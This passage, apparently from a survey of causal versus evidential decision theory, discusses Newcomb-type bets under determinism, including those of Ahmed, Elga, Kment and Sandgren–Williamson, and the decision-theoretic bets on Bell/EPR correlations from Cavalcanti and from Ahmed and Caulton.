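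The distant copy is a harder case for Loewer's formula. Suppose the macrostate shows that you and your copy are exact duplicates in identical cells but doesn't settle what either of you will decide. The probability that your copy stays silent is then close to 1 given that you do, and close to 0 given that you don't. On Loewer's formula, your copy would stay silent if you did, so a theory built on it recommends silence. Conditioning on the macrostate makes your decision probabilistically independent of the recorded past, but not of a matching event elsewhere. To get standard CDT's verdict, you would have to add the limit that light cones place on causal influence.

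### Small facts about the past

If the laws are deterministic, a different decision requires a different microstate, and a different microstate now requires a different one at every earlier time. Loewer accepts the consequence that if Nixon had pressed the button, the past would certainly have differed in some microscopic way. This raises the worry that your decisions influence the past.

He replies that you have no control over these facts. You control something only if your deciding that it should be so is correlated with its being so, and you know or have reason to believe that it is. Nobody has any idea which earlier molecules would have been elsewhere if Nixon had decided differently, and Loewer finds it immensely implausible that any past microstate meets even the first condition.

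He gives a similar answer about large events that left no trace. Suppose Atlantis existed and vanished without leaving records. Given the present macrostate, the probability that it was destroyed is very low, and equally low whether or not you lift a finger, so you can't destroy Atlantis by lifting a finger.

These replies work for ordinary decisions, but in Newcomb problems you know about a correlation between your choice and the past. Schmidt's dwarfs write a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, so its amount isn't part of the macrostate. Given that you leave the £1,000, the cheque is almost certainly for £1 million, and you know this. Both of Loewer's conditions for control hold, and his formula favours leaving the £1,000.

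The smoking gene raises the same problem. If the macrostate doesn't settle whether you have the gene, your decision to smoke may raise the probability that you have it, and you know of the correlation. By Loewer's definition, you would then have some control over your genes. A causal theorist will want to include the gene in the macrostate. Loewer concedes that the notion of a macrostate is vague and that many precise versions would serve, but the causal theorist needs a reason to choose a version that includes the gene. If her reason is that your decision can't influence your genes, she is relying on the relation that the physics was supposed to explain, much as Cartwright needed causal knowledge to choose what to hold fixed.

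Others have noticed that much depends on the level of description. Kutach (2005), in *The Physical Foundations of Causation*, points out that one state necessitates another only at the level of detailed microstates, while physics supports the causal asymmetry only for coarse-grained events. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* asks whether the causal arrow is just an artefact of our viewing the world at a macroscopic scale. The level of description hardly matters for most decisions, because both the outcomes we care about and the facts we know are macroscopic, but it does matter when a prize depends on a microscopic fact that someone has matched to your choice.

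### From an asymmetry to advice

The claim that physics contains an asymmetry between past and future is well supported, at least for macroscopic events, but it does not by itself imply that rational choice ought to follow that asymmetry.

Loewer comes closest to defending the further claim when he answers the philosopher Paul Horwich, who asked why anyone should care about a notion of counterfactual dependence as baroque as Lewis's. He replies that people whose credences approximate the statistical probabilities are more likely to get what they want. If you know that a match will probably light if you strike it in present conditions, you can start a fire. This explains why such probabilities are useful, but it doesn't favour two-boxing, because a one-boxer's credences can match them just as well and she is more likely to leave with a million.

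If macrostates replace Lewis's dependency hypotheses, CDT and EDT can use the same physics to work out the value of each choice in each macrostate. They still disagree about whether to weight a macrostate by your credence in it or by your credence in it given your decision. An evidentialist can accept the Past Hypothesis, agree that her decision won't change what is in the box, and still use the conditional credences, because her decision is evidence about which macrostate she is in.

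## Choices fixed by the past and the laws

Under standard CDT, you consider an act by holding the past fixed and changing only what you do. Determinism makes this difficult, because if it is true, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens at every other time. If you are about to keep your arm down, for example, yesterday's state and the laws already entail that you will. As McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals then implies that a different choice would have required a violation of the laws or a different distant past.

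Lewis preferred a violation of the laws, a small miracle just before your choice. This is harmless in most decisions because nothing you care about depends on the miracle, but Ahmed designed bets in which your payoff does.

### A bet on the past

You must raise your arm or keep it down, and either way you are betting on this proposition:

**P**: Yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together necessitate that you don't raise your arm.

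Kment uses these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Gain $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Gain $1 | Lose $10 |

You are certain that determinism is true and that you can't influence the past or the laws. "The actual laws" means the laws of our world, even when you are imagining another one. On Lewis's ranking, P therefore keeps its truth value whichever act you suppose. If p is your credence in P, counterfactual CDT gives these values:

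- Raising: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Keeping it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm comes out $9 ahead whatever p is, so by this calculation you should raise it. But if you raise it, P is false and you are certain to lose $1. If you keep it down, P is true and you gain $1. EDT compares these two outcomes, so it recommends keeping your arm down.

A causal theorist could repeat her answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" and say that people who keep their arms down were choosing between $10 and $1. But they could have collected the $10 only if a law of nature had failed. Kment agrees with Ahmed that raising your arm is a mistake, because it is like betting that you aren't making that very bet.

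Schwarz doesn't share this intuition. He objects that Ahmed introduces the case with the looser proposition that the past is such as to cause you to lower your hand, and it isn't clear that you lack control over whether this is true. Kment's wording is less open to this objection, since Kment mentions only yesterday's state and the laws.

You might also doubt that the bettor has a choice at all. *Causal Decision Theory is false* stipulates that she accepts "soft determinism", the view that she is free to take either bet even though earlier causes determine which she takes. Without some view like this, a determinist could never ask for advice about anything.

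### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, you are confident that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. You must affirm L or deny it, and you care only about speaking the truth. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, imagine a scientist writing the last lines of a paper on L. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

Let your credence in L be 0.9, and suppose you are equally likely to affirm or deny L whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever you said. Lewis's ranking then gives these results:

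| Situation | Credence | If you affirmed L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you will affirm it | 0.45 | You would be right | You would be right |
| L is true and you will deny it | 0.45 | You would be wrong | You would be wrong |
| L is false | 0.10 | You would be wrong | You would be right |

The surprising case is the top row, where L is true and you are going to affirm it. There, L and the past entail that you will affirm L. You could deny it only through a miracle, and in a world with that miracle L is false, so your denial would be correct. Affirming L is therefore worth 0.45 and denying it 0.55. However likely you think you are to affirm L, denying it is worth 0.1 more, which is your credence that L is false. Under EDT, affirming is worth 0.9 and denying 0.1.

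Williamson and Sandgren point out that Lewis's formula also gives the evidential figures if you use "L is true" and "L is false" as the dependency hypotheses. That division looks right, since nobody thinks you influence the laws. The problem is that Lewis's counterfactuals make the truth of L depend on your act. One of their remedies is to admit impossible worlds in which L is true, and L and the past determine that you affirm L, yet you deny it. But Kment notes that this remedy doesn't help with the bet on the past, where counterfactual CDT still recommends raising your arm.

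### Holding the laws fixed instead

Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman instead rank as nearest the worlds where all the actual laws hold without exception and the past differs all the way back, though perhaps only slightly. This ranking avoids the problem in both of Ahmed's cases. If you raised your arm, yesterday's state would have been different, P would be false, and you would lose $1. If you denied L, the laws would be the same, so you would very probably be wrong.

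Kment answers with a second bet on the laws. It has the same payoffs as the bet on the past, but it concerns a slightly different proposition:

**P₂**: The laws, together with the state that the universe was actually in yesterday, necessitate that you don't raise your arm.

Here "actually" refers to yesterday's state in our world, even when you imagine a world with a different past. The laws are the same in every world that Dorr and Goodman count as near, so P₂ keeps its truth value whichever act you suppose. The values are again 11p − 1 and 11p − 10, so you again raise your arm and lose $1. On either ranking, the laws or the past must vary, and a bet can refer to the actual version of whichever varies.

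In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz traces the difficulty to the causal theorist's reason for holding things fixed. You have no control over the past or the laws, so you should hold both fixed when you compare your options. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together leave you only one option.

### Elga's dilemma

A causal theorist might hope for some better way of supposing an act. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that none can give her all the advice she wants. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. You have the same credences and the same two options, raising your hand or keeping it down, in two problems:

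- **Betting on the laws**: You affirm D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right.
- **Newcomb on the past**: H says that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You gain a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T if you keep your hand down.

The agent wants to raise her hand when betting on the laws. In Newcomb on the past, she wants to keep it down, because she can't influence H and keeping it down leaves her better off by T either way. The proof below uses Cr_raise and Cr_keep for her credences under the supposition of each act.

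1. To affirm D, you need Cr_raise(D) > Cr_keep(not-D).
2. To keep your hand down in Newcomb on the past, however small T is compared with M, you need Cr_keep(H) ≥ Cr_raise(H).
3. If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true, so Cr_raise(H) ≥ Cr_raise(D).
4. If H is true and you keep your hand down, D must be false, so Cr_keep(not-D) ≥ Cr_keep(H).
5. Steps 2, 3 and 4 imply that Cr_keep(not-D) ≥ Cr_raise(D), which contradicts step 1.

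The argument applies to every theory that uses the shared formula for expected utility, whether the theory supposes an act by conditionalizing, by imaging or in some other way. Elga also shows that you can't hold both H and D fixed. If neither credence changed with the act, steps 3 and 4 would imply that Cr(D) ≤ Cr(H) ≤ 1 − Cr(D), so your credence in D couldn't exceed one half.

Elga describes several ways out without choosing one. An evidentialist raises her hand in both problems. Someone who holds the laws fixed can do the same, and can excuse the odd advice in Newcomb on the past on the grounds that hardly anyone has such eccentric desires about 1900. Someone else might say that you do influence the laws, if laws only summarize what happens. You could also hold the laws fixed when you bet on the laws and the past fixed when you bet on the past, but it is unclear what you should then do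 in a choice that combines the two bets.

### Fusco's answer

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) denies that you must have the same credences in both problems by the time you choose. You start with the same ones, but learning what the prizes are can change your view of what you will do, and therefore your view of what D predicts.

She illustrates this with a predictor in New Jersey. You live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. You start out 75% confident that she expected you to stay, so staying has a causal value of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and going has a causal value of 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, you lean towards staying, become more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and end up staying.

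In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she expected. Going is better by $5 either way, so you go, and by the end you are confident that she expected you to go. You began both problems with the same credences and rationally made opposite choices. Fusco concludes that Elga has ruled out making both of the causal theorist's choices with the same final credences, but not with the same initial credences.

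If you faced both New Jersey problems at once, you would have one set of credences, but the prizes would also be combined. Going would then be better if the predictor expected you to go, and staying better if she expected you to stay. Neither act dominates, so a causal theorist can choose either without violating her principles. Fusco says the same about combining Elga's two problems, unless the bonus for keeping your hand down is larger than the prize for being right about D.

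In the New Jersey story, if the predictor expected you to stay and you go to Secaucus, you find nothing there. In Elga's problems, by contrast, if D and the past entail that you will affirm D and you deny it instead, then D is false and your denial wins. Fusco accepts steps 3 and 4 for the sake of argument, and she holds H fixed because you can't influence it. Those two steps and a fixed H imply that denying D looks at least as good as affirming it, whatever credences you have reached, so deliberation can never put affirming D ahead. She could give up step 3 or step 4, but Elga's proof would then fail without any change in your credences.

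### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment starts from the principle that you should hold fixed everything you are certain your decision doesn't affect, including the laws. If these facts rule out an act, no possible world contains both the facts and the act, so there is no world in which to evaluate the act. He therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

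If those facts settle what you do, they allow only the act you actually perform. Assuming that they allow you to raise your arm then amounts to assuming that you raise it, which is how you evaluate an act under EDT. If they leave your choice open, you can imagine a different act without a miracle or a different past, and you can use counterfactual CDT. When you don't know which is the case, you take a weighted average:

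U(A) = w × EDT's value for A + (1 − w) × CDT's value for A

You calculate EDT's value assuming that the unaffected facts settle your choice, and CDT's value assuming that they don't. The weight w is your credence that those facts settle your choice, given that they allow A.

In the bet on the past, you are certain of determinism, so w is 1 and you keep your arm down. The same is true of Kment's second bet on the laws. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and your credence that the box is full is 0.5. If you are certain that unaffected facts settle your choice, the expected values are EDT's, 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. If you are certain they don't, the expected values are standard CDT's, 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

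Between these extremes, one-boxing is better whenever w is above 1/980. Suppose you are evenly undecided between one-boxing and two-boxing, and the predictor is equally accurate whether or not determinism is true. You should then one-box if your credence that unaffected facts settle your choice is above about 0.002. Most people who take determinism at all seriously are more confident in it than that, so in practice Kment's theory implies that they should one-box.

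It doesn't always agree with EDT about determinism, though. In one of Kment's cases, exactly one of three blackboards has a true message on it:

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and L and the past entail that you will deny L | 0.6 |
| L is true, and L and the past entail that you will affirm L | 0.1 |
| L is false, and the laws leave your choice open | 0.3 |

To evaluate affirming L, you set aside the message that rules it out. Affirming is then worth 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and denying is worth 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.33. You should therefore deny L even though you are 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But with his remaining figures, 70% of people who affirm L in this situation would be right, compared with 30% of those who deny it.

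Kment's theory also depends on knowing which facts your decision affects. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, the laws and yesterday's state together entail the whole of history, and so do the laws and tomorrow's state. The two combinations are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds. Kment still counts only yesterday's state as unaffected by your decision. He can do this because he treats causal influence as a relation between finely described facts, but he assumes that relation rather than deriving it from the laws.

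### The cost to dominance

Kment has to give up the causal version of the dominance principle, which supports two-boxing. He thinks the bet on the past already refutes it. Raising your arm is better by $9 whether P is true or false, and P doesn't depend counterfactually on your act, yet you lose money by raising your arm.

He replaces it with a narrower principle, which also requires that your credence in each state stay the same when you assume, of either act, that the unaffected facts allow it. A determinist can't use this principle to defend two-boxing, because for her, assuming that the facts allow one-boxing is the same as assuming that she one-boxes, which raises her credence that the box is full. Someone who is certain that her choice is open can still use it.

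Kment's theory also produces a sudden jump. Suppose you become convinced that the past gives one of your choices a chance of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. Two-boxing stays ahead by 1,000 in each case. Once you become certain that the past completely settles your choice, one-boxing is ahead by 979,000. Kment replies that the credences he uses jump at the same point, because the assumption that an act is possible implies that you will do it only once you have that certainty. This explains where the jump comes from, but someone who finds it implausible that such a small change should matter can object to using those credences.

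### Joyce's reply

According to Sandgren and Williamson (2020) in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Joyce defends CDT by denying that you really face a choice when each state you consider entails a single act. He thinks you are then working out what you will do rather than deciding. He doesn't say this about every choice in a deterministic world. You can decide whether to take an umbrella by considering only whether it will rain, since you don't care what the past and the laws entail about your taking it. In the bet on the past, you can't ignore what they entail about your act, because your winnings depend on it.

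Kment discusses a version in which you are confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce recommends evaluating your options only on the assumption that it is false, and so raising your arm. To show where this leads, Kment offers you another bet:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | Gain $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | Lose $1,000,000 | Gain $1 |

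If you ignore the possibility that determinism is true, you should bet against determinism to try to win the dollar, however confident you are that you will lose a million. Joyce would have to explain why his advice doesn't extend to this case.

Sandgren and Williamson object that your freedom shouldn't depend on what you care about. If you can choose in a deterministic world whether to take an umbrella, you don't lose that ability when someone offers you a bet on determinism. They also describe a choice among three acts in which each possible state of the past rules out only one. One act pays $100 only in the state that rules it out, and otherwise pays nothing. The other two pay $10 in every state that allows them. Two acts remain possible in every state, so you have a real choice even by Joyce's standard, but if you count the $100, you may pursue a prize you can't get.

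### Leaving out unlawful outcomes

In Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, you leave out such prizes before you calculate. For each act, you exclude any state in which you are certain that doing the act would violate the laws. You then scale up your credences in the remaining states and apply Lewis's formula.

In one example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past that, together with the laws, entails that she won't take a certain bet. If she takes it and the proposition is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If she takes it and the proposition is false, she loses $10. Given her present credences, the bet's expected value under CDT is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson exclude the outcome in which she wins the car, so taking the bet would certainly lose her $10 and she should refuse. Under the same procedure,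 you should keep your arm down in the bet on the past.

Sandgren and Williamson deny that their repair is a form of evidential decision theory, because it excludes an outcome for violating the laws of nature, not for being bad news. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, both choices are possible whether the box is full or empty, so the repair excludes nothing and a determinist should two-box. Under Kment's theory, the same determinist should one-box. A causal theorist who wants to keep recommending two-boxing therefore has a reason to prefer Sandgren and Williamson's repair.

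Sandgren and Williamson's theory doesn't handle the bet on the laws unless they add something like impossible worlds. Kment also tests it with a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 0.4 chance of landing heads. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Since P is false whenever you raise your arm, you have a 0.4 chance of winning if you raise it and a 0.6 chance if you keep it down. But you could lawfully win or lose either way, so Kment thinks Sandgren and Williamson have no outcome to exclude. They would then value raising your arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, and would advise you to raise it.

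They could avoid this by dividing the states by both P and the coin and, when they evaluate raising your arm, excluding the states in which P is true. But Lewis's dependency hypotheses don't separate all of these states, because if the coin landed heads, each act pays the same whether or not P is true.

Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure you must be that an outcome is unlawful before you exclude it. If you must be certain, then someone who is only 99% sure that P settles her choice should raise her arm and will very probably lose $1. If high confidence is enough, they need a threshold, and a tiny change in confidence that crosses it could reverse the advice.

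## Bets on entangled particles

Ahmed's bets on determinism concern propositions that nobody could check. Entangled particles produce correlations that physicists measure in the laboratory. No predictor is involved, but the causal structure behind these correlations is still disputed.

Two particles are entangled when quantum mechanics describes them jointly in a way that can't be split into a separate description of each. A physicist can send such a pair to two distant laboratories and measure each particle's spin along any direction she picks, called the measurement setting. Each measurement gives one of two results. Over many pairs, the results at each laboratory look like tosses of a fair coin whatever the settings are, and a pattern appears only when someone compares the results from both laboratories.

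### What fixed instructions can't do

The pattern is easiest to see in a game. In each round, Alice and Charlie each press a red or green button at random. The button sets the direction of a measurement, which gives +1 or −1. If both press green, they win when their results differ. Otherwise, they win when their results match. They are far apart and press simultaneously, so no signal about one player's choice can reach the other in time.

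Suppose each particle carries a fixed instruction for each button. To win every round, the instructions would have to meet four conditions:

1. Alice's red result equals Charlie's red result.
2. Alice's red result equals Charlie's green result.
3. Alice's green result equals Charlie's red result.
4. Alice's green result differs from Charlie's green result.

The first three conditions make all four results equal, which contradicts the fourth. Every set of instructions therefore loses for at least one of the four combinations of buttons, and Alice and Charlie can win at most 75% of rounds on average. With suitable settings, quantum mechanics allows about 85%. Experiments have repeatedly exceeded this 75% limit. *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* (Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, 2017) cites a loophole-free test from 2015. "EPR" stands for Einstein, Podolsky and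 Rosen, whose thought experiment drew attention to entangled pairs.

John Bell proved in 1964 that the trouble goes beyond fixed instructions. Let λ be all the hidden facts about the particles, A and B the two settings, and a and b the two results. Bell's theorem rules out any account of the correlations that makes both of these assumptions:

- **Local causality**: given λ and the setting at one laboratory, the setting and result at the other make no difference to the probability of the local result.
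- **Statistical independence**: λ is independent of the settings.

Together they imply that

P(a, b | A, B) = Σ P(λ) × P(a | A, λ) × P(b | B, λ)

and no probabilities of this form allow more than 75% wins.

### Cavalcanti's game

The physicist Eric Cavalcanti noticed that standard CDT can give an agent's weights the same form, with dependency hypotheses in place of λ. The agent gives each hypothesis the same weight whichever act she supposes. Cavalcanti turns this into a bet in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009, published in a journal in 2010).

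Alice has a long row of sealed boxes in Amsterdam, and Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. Pressing a box's red or green button releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. For each combination of buttons, the host multiplies the two numbers from each pair of boxes and averages the products. Writing ⟨rg⟩ for the average when Alice presses red and Charlie green, he calculates

F = ⟨rr⟩ + ⟨rg⟩ + ⟨gr⟩ − ⟨gg⟩

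If the four combinations are equally common, the share of winning rounds in the earlier game is 1/2 + F/8. This share is at most 75% with fixed instructions, where the limit is F = 2, and about 85% at the quantum maximum of F = 2√2, or about 2.828. Alice can play for a million dollars or take $1,000 and leave.

| | F is above 2.8 | F is 2.8 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Play | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Don't play | $1,000 | $1,000 |

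The host explains that the marbles are already in the boxes, and that the maker of the boxes somehow anticipated which buttons people would press. Almost everyone who has played has won. Under EDT, playing is worth nearly $1,000,000, so Alice should play. Under CDT, as Cavalcanti applies it, she holds the marbles fixed and ignores their correlation with the buttons. Her expected F is then at most 2, and with enough boxes the causal probability that F exceeds 2.8 is almost zero, so she should take the $1,000.

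Experimenters can run this game in a laboratory with entangled particles and no anticipating boxes. CDT's advice then depends on what explains the correlations, and Cavalcanti considers four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Explanation of the correlations | CDT's advice if you are certain of it |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | Nothing causes them | Don't play, according to Cavalcanti |
| Nonlocal causation | A setting influences the distant particle | Play |
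| Superdeterminism | The settings and the hidden facts share causes in the past | Don't play, according to Cavalcanti |
| Retrocausality | A setting influences the particles' earlier state | Play |

His argument then runs as follows:

1. CDT needs an account of which events your act can influence.
2. On some of these hypotheses, you influence neither the hidden facts nor the distant result, so your causal probabilities keep F at or below 2.
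3. You should give these hypotheses some credence ε, however small, because nobody has ruled them out.
4. Your causal expectation of F is therefore at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), which is below 2√2.
5. Someone can set the winning threshold between those two figures, and you should then bet against what quantum mechanics predicts.
6. All four hypotheses predict the same results, so watching the game can't change ε, and you should go on making the losing bet.

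Step 5 doesn't follow given the prizes in the table. The same hypothesis is true in every round, so over many rounds your causal probabilities put F either near 2.83 or at about 2 or less, not near the average of the two. If ε is 0.01, playing has a causal value of about 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so you should play. With a threshold just below 2√2 and enough rounds, you should decline only if ε is above 0.999.

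Making the prize grow with F repairs the argument. Suppose a ticket costs $2,825 and pays F × $1,000. With ε at 0.01, its causal value is at most 0.01 × $2,000 + 0.99 × $2,828, or about $2,820, so by that measure you should refuse it. Its evidential value is about $2,828. With enough rounds, refusing gives up an almost certain gain of about $3.

A referee asked Cavalcanti whether an agent may ignore very unlikely hypotheses, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti answered that we ignore them because we expect them not to affect the decision. The tea hypothesis is also cancelled out by an equally arbitrary one, that not drinking the tea will destroy the universe. Neither reason applies to the ticket, whose price is chosen so that the small credence does affect the decision.

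### Ahmed and Caulton's bets

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, reach a similar conclusion but reject Cavalcanti's reasoning. He treats Alice's and Charlie's buttons as if both were part of the act under consideration. But to Alice, Charlie's choice is a fact about the world, and she should allow for its correlation with the marbles.

A simple case shows that this objection is right. Suppose the maker of the boxes anticipates only Charlie's button presses. When Charlie is going to press red, both of Alice's marbles match his red one. When he is going to press green, her red marble matches his green one and her green marble doesn't. They win every round whichever button Alice presses, and her choice doesn't correlate with the marbles. A causal theorist in her position should play. CDT's advice therefore depends on whose choices the hidden facts correlate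 with, and not on superdeterminism alone.

Ahmed and Caulton avoid the problem by letting one person set both devices. Each device has a switch with positions 1, 2 and 3 and displays "Yes" or "No". The readings always match when the switches are in the same position, and match 25% of the time when the positions differ. Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* describes the version in Ahmed's book, where you set the switches to two different positions of your choice and then bet.

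| Bet | Prize if you win | Quantum probability of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading | $2 | 0.25 | $0.50 |
| Different readings | $1 | 0.75 | $0.75 |

Under EDT, you should bet that the readings will differ. Now suppose you think the particles carry fixed instructions, which correlate with your settings but which you don't influence. Both particles must carry the same instructions, because the readings always match when the switches do. There are three positions and only two possible readings, so at least two positions must share a reading. If you hold the instructions fixed, your credences in a match at positions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 must therefore add up to at least 1.

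If each of these credences is one third, every bet has a causal value of about $0.67. Whatever the credences are, some bet on the same reading has at least as high a causal value as every bet on different readings. Raising the prize for the same reading to $2.10 breaks any tie. With credences of one third, a bet on the same reading then has a causal value of $0.70, although its expected value calculated from the quantum probability is about $0.53.

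Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to people who reject fixed instructions and think that distant readings correlate without any causal connection. You put both switches in the same position and may pay z dollars for a bet that returns $1 if the readings match. If your causal credence in a match is x, the bet is worth x − z. There are two possibilities:

- **x is below 1.** If z is between x and 1, you should refuse the bet under CDT, though it is certain to pay.
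- **x is 1.** Let p and q be the chances of "Yes" on the two devices. Ahmed and Caulton think a causal theorist must treat the readings as independent, so pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1. This is possible only if p and q are both 0 or both 1. Each reading is then as good as fixed in advance, and the argument about instructions applies again.

Ahmed and Caulton find that CDT and EDT conflict on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, and they construct bets for anyone who gives some credence to any of the three. They concede that the two theories do not conflict on the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality.

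### Changing the causal story

A causal theorist can avoid these losses by accepting Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and the setting at one laboratory influences the particle at the other. Her dependency hypotheses then specify what the distant result would be under each setting. She still weights them by Cr(K), but the limit of 2 on F no longer applies, and CDT and EDT both recommend playing.

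This reply needs an influence that travels faster than light. Nobody could use it to send a message, because nobody knows the particles' exact positions, and averaging over the possible positions hides the influence. Some philosophers conclude that relativity forbids only faster-than-light signals and allows such influences. Bell thought "signal" was too vague to use in a physical principle, because it is unclear who or what counts as able to send one.

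Playing is also the right choice if there is backward causation. If your settings influence the particles' earlier state, that state is an effect of your act, so CDT doesn't hold it fixed. CDT's rule is again unchanged. But a two-boxer who accepts this reply has to explain why a correlation with the past makes backward influence credible in the laboratory but not in Newcomb's problem.

Superdeterminism gives up statistical independence without adding any new influence. If the shared past correlates the particles' instructions with your measurement settings, your choice of settings is evidence about the instructions but doesn't affect them, just as in Newcomb's problem when the predictor has read your disposition. CDT then favours the losing bet, and a causal theorist can repeat Lewis's answer that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

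She loses one of her best supporting arguments, though. In Newcomb's problem, a friend could look into the opaque box and would hope that you take both boxes. In Cavalcanti's story, opening a box destroys the marbles, and pressing one button destroys the marble of the other colour. Cavalcanti argues that the hidden facts must stay hidden from everyone, because someone who knew them could send signals faster than light. So no friend could know all the instructions, even in principle.

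The laboratory records and the formula for causal expected utility are the same on all three accounts, and only the dependency hypotheses differ. Cavalcanti concludes that the bets people accept under CDT would reveal how much credence they give to rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, although no experiment distinguishes those interpretations. A causal theorist can accept this, since she expects advice to vary with causal beliefs. But she then has to settle a dispute in the foundations of physics before she can price a bet, while an evidentialist needs only the recorded frequencies.

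### Counting correlations without causes

Schwarz thinks a causal theorist can make the winning bets without any of these causal stories, and so do Koberinski and colleagues. If you set the switches to 1 and 2, the quantum chance of a match is 0.25. A causal theorist can use that chance directly, and so value the bet on different readings at $0.75 and the bet on the same reading at $0.50. Multiplying the chances for the two devices, as Ahmed and Caulton do, relies on an assumption that someone who accepts acausal correlation has already rejected. Koberinski and colleagues add that an evidentialist who made the same assumptions would also bet against the evidence.

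Ahmed and Caulton had tried to block this reply by suggesting that the chances relevant to CDT can vary from run to run and so needn't match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that this variation doesn't help, because if the chances in every run stay within Bell's limit, so does their average. The exception is when the variation correlates with the settings, which violates statistical independence.

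The reply therefore works for acausal correlations between the readings but not for superdeterminism. Koberinski and colleagues blame the losses in the superdeterministic case on fixed instructions rather than on CDT, citing a further theorem against hidden facts of this kind. But instructions that vary with the settings can reproduce all the frequencies in Ahmed and Caulton's bets, as the anticipating boxes do in Cavalcanti's. CDT and EDT still give different advice to someone who believes in such varying instructions.

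For everyone else, the reply changes which relations CDT counts without changing the causal facts. Koberinski and colleagues regard "cause" as a stand-in for physical dependencies, some of which may be acausal. Cavalcanti (2016), in *Bell's theorem and the measurement problem*, considers revising the concept of causation itself to reduce the conflict between quantum theory and relativity.

If lawlike correlations can count in a decision without being causal, a one-boxer will ask why the correlation between her choice and the prediction doesn't. Koberinski and colleagues still recommend two-boxing when the prediction comes from a personality test taken two days earlier. They can reply that the traits behind the test answers explain that correlation, whereas no common cause independent of the measurement settings explains the quantum correlation. This difference separates the cases exactly,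 but a one-boxer can ask why it should matter to choice, as she can about the tests in Price and Liu's dilemma.

The same criterion excludes the link between two copies of a program. Each copy's output follows from its own code and input, so the copies behave like particles with fixed instructions. They could win at most 75% of rounds on average in Alice and Charlie's game.
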